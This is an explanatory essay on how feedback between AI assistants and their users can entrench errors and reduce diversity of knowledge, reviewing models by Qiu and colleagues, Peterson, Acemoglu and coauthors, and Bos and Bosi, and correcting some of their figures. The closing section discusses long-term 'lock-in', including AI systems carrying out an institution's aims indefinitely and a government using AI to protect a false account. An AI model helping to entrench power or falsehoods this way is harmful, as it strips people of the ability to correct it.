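The general theorem covers any trust matrix and depends on its spectral radius, the factor by which repeated rounds eventually multiply the weights. Here the radius is the square root of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, with a square root because an echo takes two rounds to go from people to the model and back. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate where it should use the one for the aggregate estimate. The printed version can't be right, because an average of one's own measurements always tends toward the truth. The result does hold for the aggregate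 estimate, which the proof uses.

Whether a popular assistant crosses the threshold depends partly on whether the model's trust in each user shrinks as more people join. If it doesn't shrink, and 100 million users each have a trust of 0.1 in the model, the model's trust in each user would need to be only one ten-millionth. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people usually give each member of a large group less weight. If the model divides a fixed amount of trust, *c*, among its users, the total is *c*λ₂ however many users there are, where λ₂ is their trust in the model. With *c* at 1, the group never crosses the threshold as long as λ₂ is below 1. The paper doesn't estimate either trust level for a real assistant.

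### Why early mistakes last

A simpler version with only one number shows which evidence survives above the threshold. Each new observation enters with a weight of 1, and each round multiplies the weight of all earlier observations by 1.2. After three rounds the weights are 1.44, 1.2 and 1. In the long run, the first observation keeps about 17 percent of the total weight, and the first four keep more than half. The first ten keep

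1 − 1.2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.84,

or 84 percent, however many observations follow. In the full model, 100 people and trust levels of 0.12 produce the same growth of 1.2 per round.

Suppose the first ten observations of the tower's height come from a guidebook that wrongly gives 60 meters, and every later observation gives the correct 50. After 1,000 observations, an ordinary average would be 50.1 meters, but the echoing belief would stay at about 58.4.

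The theorem counts any deviation from the truth as false, however small. If the early observers make independent mistakes, the final belief is about as accurate as an ordinary average of eleven observations. If each observation were itself the average of 100 people's independent measurements, the final error would typically be about 3 percent of the error in a single measurement. The danger therefore comes mainly from mistakes that many early observers share, such as one they all copied from the same guidebook.

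### One hundred simulated opinions

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions in ordinary language. They used OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The opinions came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and covered four questions, including whether population decline is good for young people and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. The authority took its opinions from the group, but the researchers told the simulated people that it was an expert. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

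On all four questions, the group converged on a position near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions at first formed two opposing camps and averaged about 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions probably contributed to these extremes. They required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and forbade them to call anything "a complex issue". They also told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, and the printed transcripts show it choosing from only five at a time. Repeatedly choosing from small samples gradually removes variety, as in the reweighted die example, even if nobody counts evidence twice.

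The four questions have no agreed answers, and no new evidence arrived during the runs. The simulation therefore shows disagreement disappearing but doesn't test whether a false belief survives contrary evidence. Qiu and colleagues would like future simulations to include new evidence alongside the authority.

### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a website over about a year. If models and users were reinforcing each other's ideas, people's messages should have become less varied, especially after the site switched to a model version that OpenAI had trained on newer human data.

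A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". The researchers arranged these in a tree, with small clusters of similar concepts inside larger ones. For any two concepts, they found the smallest cluster that contains both. Their measure, lineage diversity, is

1 − log(average of *T*/*S*) / log *T*,

where *T* is the size of the whole tree and *S* is the size of that smallest cluster. The average covers random pairs of concepts from people's messages. The score is 1 if all concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

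The formula is very sensitive to repetition. The score would be about 0.45 if one random pair in 1,000 were identical and the others unrelated, and about 0.30 if one pair in 100 were identical. A few users who kept returning to the same subject could therefore lower the score considerably. The researchers also checked their results with other measures of diversity that should be less sensitive to such repetition.

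The researchers focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Diversity tended to fall as the heaviest users had more conversations, but it rose with use among light users, perhaps because they were discovering new things to do with the model.

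The evidence from version changes is stronger, because a gradual change in who uses the site would not cause a sudden break in the trend on the day of a switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. For the last GPT-3.5 version, however, two of the other measures showed no clear change and one pointed toward more diversity.

A new version might also have attracted different users or driven some away, so the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. After version changes, these users' diversity was lower on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure.

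Even a clear drop after each switch would not establish the whole loop. A new version might attract more use for a few popular tasks because it is better at them. It might also steer conversations toward fewer subjects without having learned anything from its users. The analysis counts the subjects people mention, whatever they believe about them, so someone who thinks vaccines cause autism and someone who rejects the idea mention the same concepts. A population that abandoned several myths for one correct answer could score as less diverse.

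Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, which would separate the effect of the answers from changes in who uses the chatbot.

### Losing what few people know

Knowledge can also disappear without anyone counting evidence twice. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) represents everything worth knowing as a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI-generated sample that never comes from the tails, or do nothing. The most recent 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so exploring neglected tails should become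 profitable.

Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples had no discount, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50 percent cheaper. (The last figure is more than four times the first, although the paper gives the ratio as 3.2.)

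The loss grew over time only when new generations took over, because each generation treated existing public knowledge as the full range of what there was to know. With low prices alone, the tails became thinner but the loss stabilized. People preserved more rare knowledge when they learned its value faster. The loss was minimal when the AI left out only the most extreme samples.

A correction to a widespread error begins as rare knowledge. Peterson mentions Aristarchus of Samos, who proposed in the third century BCE that the Earth goes around the Sun. Astronomers might have reconsidered the idea sooner if later generations had not neglected his works. Peterson's model assumes that the AI always omits rare knowledge, but an assistant with web search can find an obscure page if someone asks the right question. The effect of low prices is more certain. As Druck and Smith note, writers could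 already rely on Google's top results, but AI makes such derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that people who work out a problem for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice can replace this work and so reduce what people contribute. The Stone Center's summary of the research, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), warns that the shared stock of useful general knowledge could gradually disappear.

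*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but disputes how likely the worst outcome is. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI advice improves, which they did not measure. They also assume that AI can't create general knowledge itself, an assumption that is increasingly hard to defend.

One remedy is for people to learn for themselves when a copied answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a test of this by Collins and colleagues, who simulated Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes little effort and spreads through a population without making it better off on average. Adding an AI to copy from didn't resolve the paradox, but letting people relearn after a failed copy did. The remedy works only when people notice the failure, and an error such as a false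 date may never cause a failure for them to notice.

### Does slower retraining help?

Two recent models give opposite answers to this question. They differ mainly in whether new evidence keeps arriving after the start.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give each person only one measurement, at the start. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI also averages everyone's beliefs, and people give some weight to its output. Eventually everyone agrees on a weighted average of the original measurements. The best possible result is their ordinary average, so any error comes from giving some people's measurements too much weight.

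Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and everyone is five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to someone outside it. Without any AI, the majority has 76 percent of the influence on the final belief by the paper's formulas, compared with a fair share of 67 percent. The table shows the majority's influence when people give a fifth of their attention to an AI.

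| Majority's share of the AI's training weight | AI replaces half of its output each round | AI replaces a tenth each round |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 82 percent | 86 percent |
| 67 percent | 72 percent | 69 percent |
| 40 percent | 59 percent | 49 percent |

An AI that updates more slowly stays closer to its first output, which it formed before people had influenced one another. This helps when the training data represent the groups fairly, but does more damage when they don't. In practice, a developer doesn't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that below a certain updating speed, some choices of training weights improve on having no AI across the whole range of these conditions, but above it, practically none do.

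In the model, local AI systems, each trained on the people with firsthand knowledge of one topic, improve the final belief on every topic. Replacing them with a single global system makes that belief worse on at least one topic. The advantage depends on knowing which people have firsthand knowledge, which may be easy for local news but much harder for a disputed medical claim.

An AI that updates slowly would also preserve early mistakes, as keeping old training data does. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues can't capture this harm, because nobody in it ever makes a better measurement.

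In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) assume instead that people keep removing errors. Their model reduces to two equations for the average error in society, *e*, and the error in the AI's output, *a*:

*e*(next) = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α*e* + μ(1 − κ)*a*]

*a*(next) = γ*a* + (1 − γ)*e*

Here δ is the share of errors that people remove by checking or forgetting, μ is the share of information that comes from AI, and α is the factor by which people amplify errors as they pass them on. A regulator filters out a share κ of the AI's errors. The AI keeps a share γ of its old training data and takes the rest from society.

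Errors die out if the spectral radius of this two-equation system is below 1. That is equivalent to

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

Suppose people amplify errors by 20 percent, remove 10 percent of them, and get 30 percent of their information from an unfiltered AI. The left side is then about 1.03, so errors grow. Filtering out a tenth of the AI's errors would be just enough to stop the growth. The growth would also stop if people removed a little over 12 percent of errors instead of 10 percent.

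In this example, errors would grow even faster without AI, because the left side would be 1.08. The AI in the model repeats errors without amplifying them. Under Bos and Bosi's formula, if errors die out when people talk only to one another, they also die out at any level of AI use, even with no filtering. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a society that is stable without AI needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI.

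Relying on AI can still make errors last much longer. Suppose people remove 10 percent of errors per round and don't amplify the rest. Without AI, the average error halves in about 7 rounds. If half of people's information comes from an AI that keeps 90 percent of its old training data, each halving eventually takes about 44 rounds. If the AI keeps only half of its old data, it takes about 14. Faster retraining helps here because people's checking has made society more accurate than the AI's old data.

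The best retraining speed depends on where the new training data come from. Slow retraining preserves older and more independent evidence, which helps when people are mostly repeating the AI, while fast retraining spreads people's corrections when they are checking its claims against the world. Bos and Bosi also find that errors fade more slowly in segregated networks, and that filtering the most influential sources works better than filtering all sources equally.

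### How long could a false fact last?

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" more broadly, often for states that might last thousands or even millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill applies the term to a system of values that takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. In 2025 he argued in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, that several events with extremely persistent effects are fairly likely to occur within our lifetimes. In his summary of the essay for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among the possible causes, but adds that he isn't very confident that such events will occur.

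Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain in *AGI and Lock-in* how an institution might last that long. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. It could remove some of the things that have ended past regimes, such as the aging and death of leaders. An institution could store a detailed description of its aims in many places, correct any copying errors, and have AI systems carry out those aims.

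The blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. Lock-in would then not be permanent, but it could still last an extremely long time.

A computer can preserve a false birth date and a set of values equally reliably. A birth register can show that the date is wrong, but no document can settle in the same way whether a value is wrong. People also usually want their values to last, while hardly anyone wants to preserve a mistaken date.

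The echo model suggests that evidence might still arrive too late to correct an error. If weights grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, a correction would need the weight of about 45,000 observations to move the existing belief halfway after 50 rounds, and about 280,000 after 60. The model fits questions with only weak or noisy evidence, such as whether a diet prevents a disease, much better than questions that a trusted record can settle. Someone who trusts a birth register would replace a wrong date rather than average the register with 45,000 repetitions of the error.

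Errors can last a long time when the available evidence doesn't settle a question. Aristarchus proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun about 1,800 years before Copernicus argued for it in his 1543 book. Astronomers observed the sky throughout that time, but their observations didn't clearly favor either this theory or the Earth-centered one. Errors about some historical facts are even harder to correct because nobody can observe the events again. If a fire destroys the only register that recorded an event, a false date for it might never be corrected, though nobody would then be ignoring better evidence.

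Rival models help only if they draw on different evidence. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, 100 people with trust levels of 0.12 have a total echo of 1.44. If half of them used a second model that learned only from its own users, each group's echo would fall to 0.72 and both groups would converge on the truth. But if all 100 people consulted both models and trusted each as much as before, the total echo would double to 2.88. They would think they were checking one model against the other, but they would be counting their own evidence even more often.

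AI systems that check claims themselves could break the loop. A model that gets a date from a register doesn't have to rely on what its users believe, so its λ₁ for that question can be close to zero. Such systems could also check millions of minor claims that no human editor has time for. They would still miss records that nobody has put online, and a checker could share the blind spots of the model that made the error, as Grok may have when it reviewed its own edits. Qiu and colleagues leave open how far fact-checking and AI's independent abilities would counteract the loop.

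Given these ways of finding out, an ordinary factual error seems likely to last for years or decades after good evidence is available, but not for centuries. The main exception is an error that a powerful institution wants to keep. A government that controlled the archives and the AI systems could protect a false account of its origins for as long as it held power.

A temporary error could also have permanent effects if people acted on it before it was corrected. Suppose a government relied on a false claim when it wrote the rules for an institution of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe. Historians might correct the claim ten years later, but the institution would keep following the rules.
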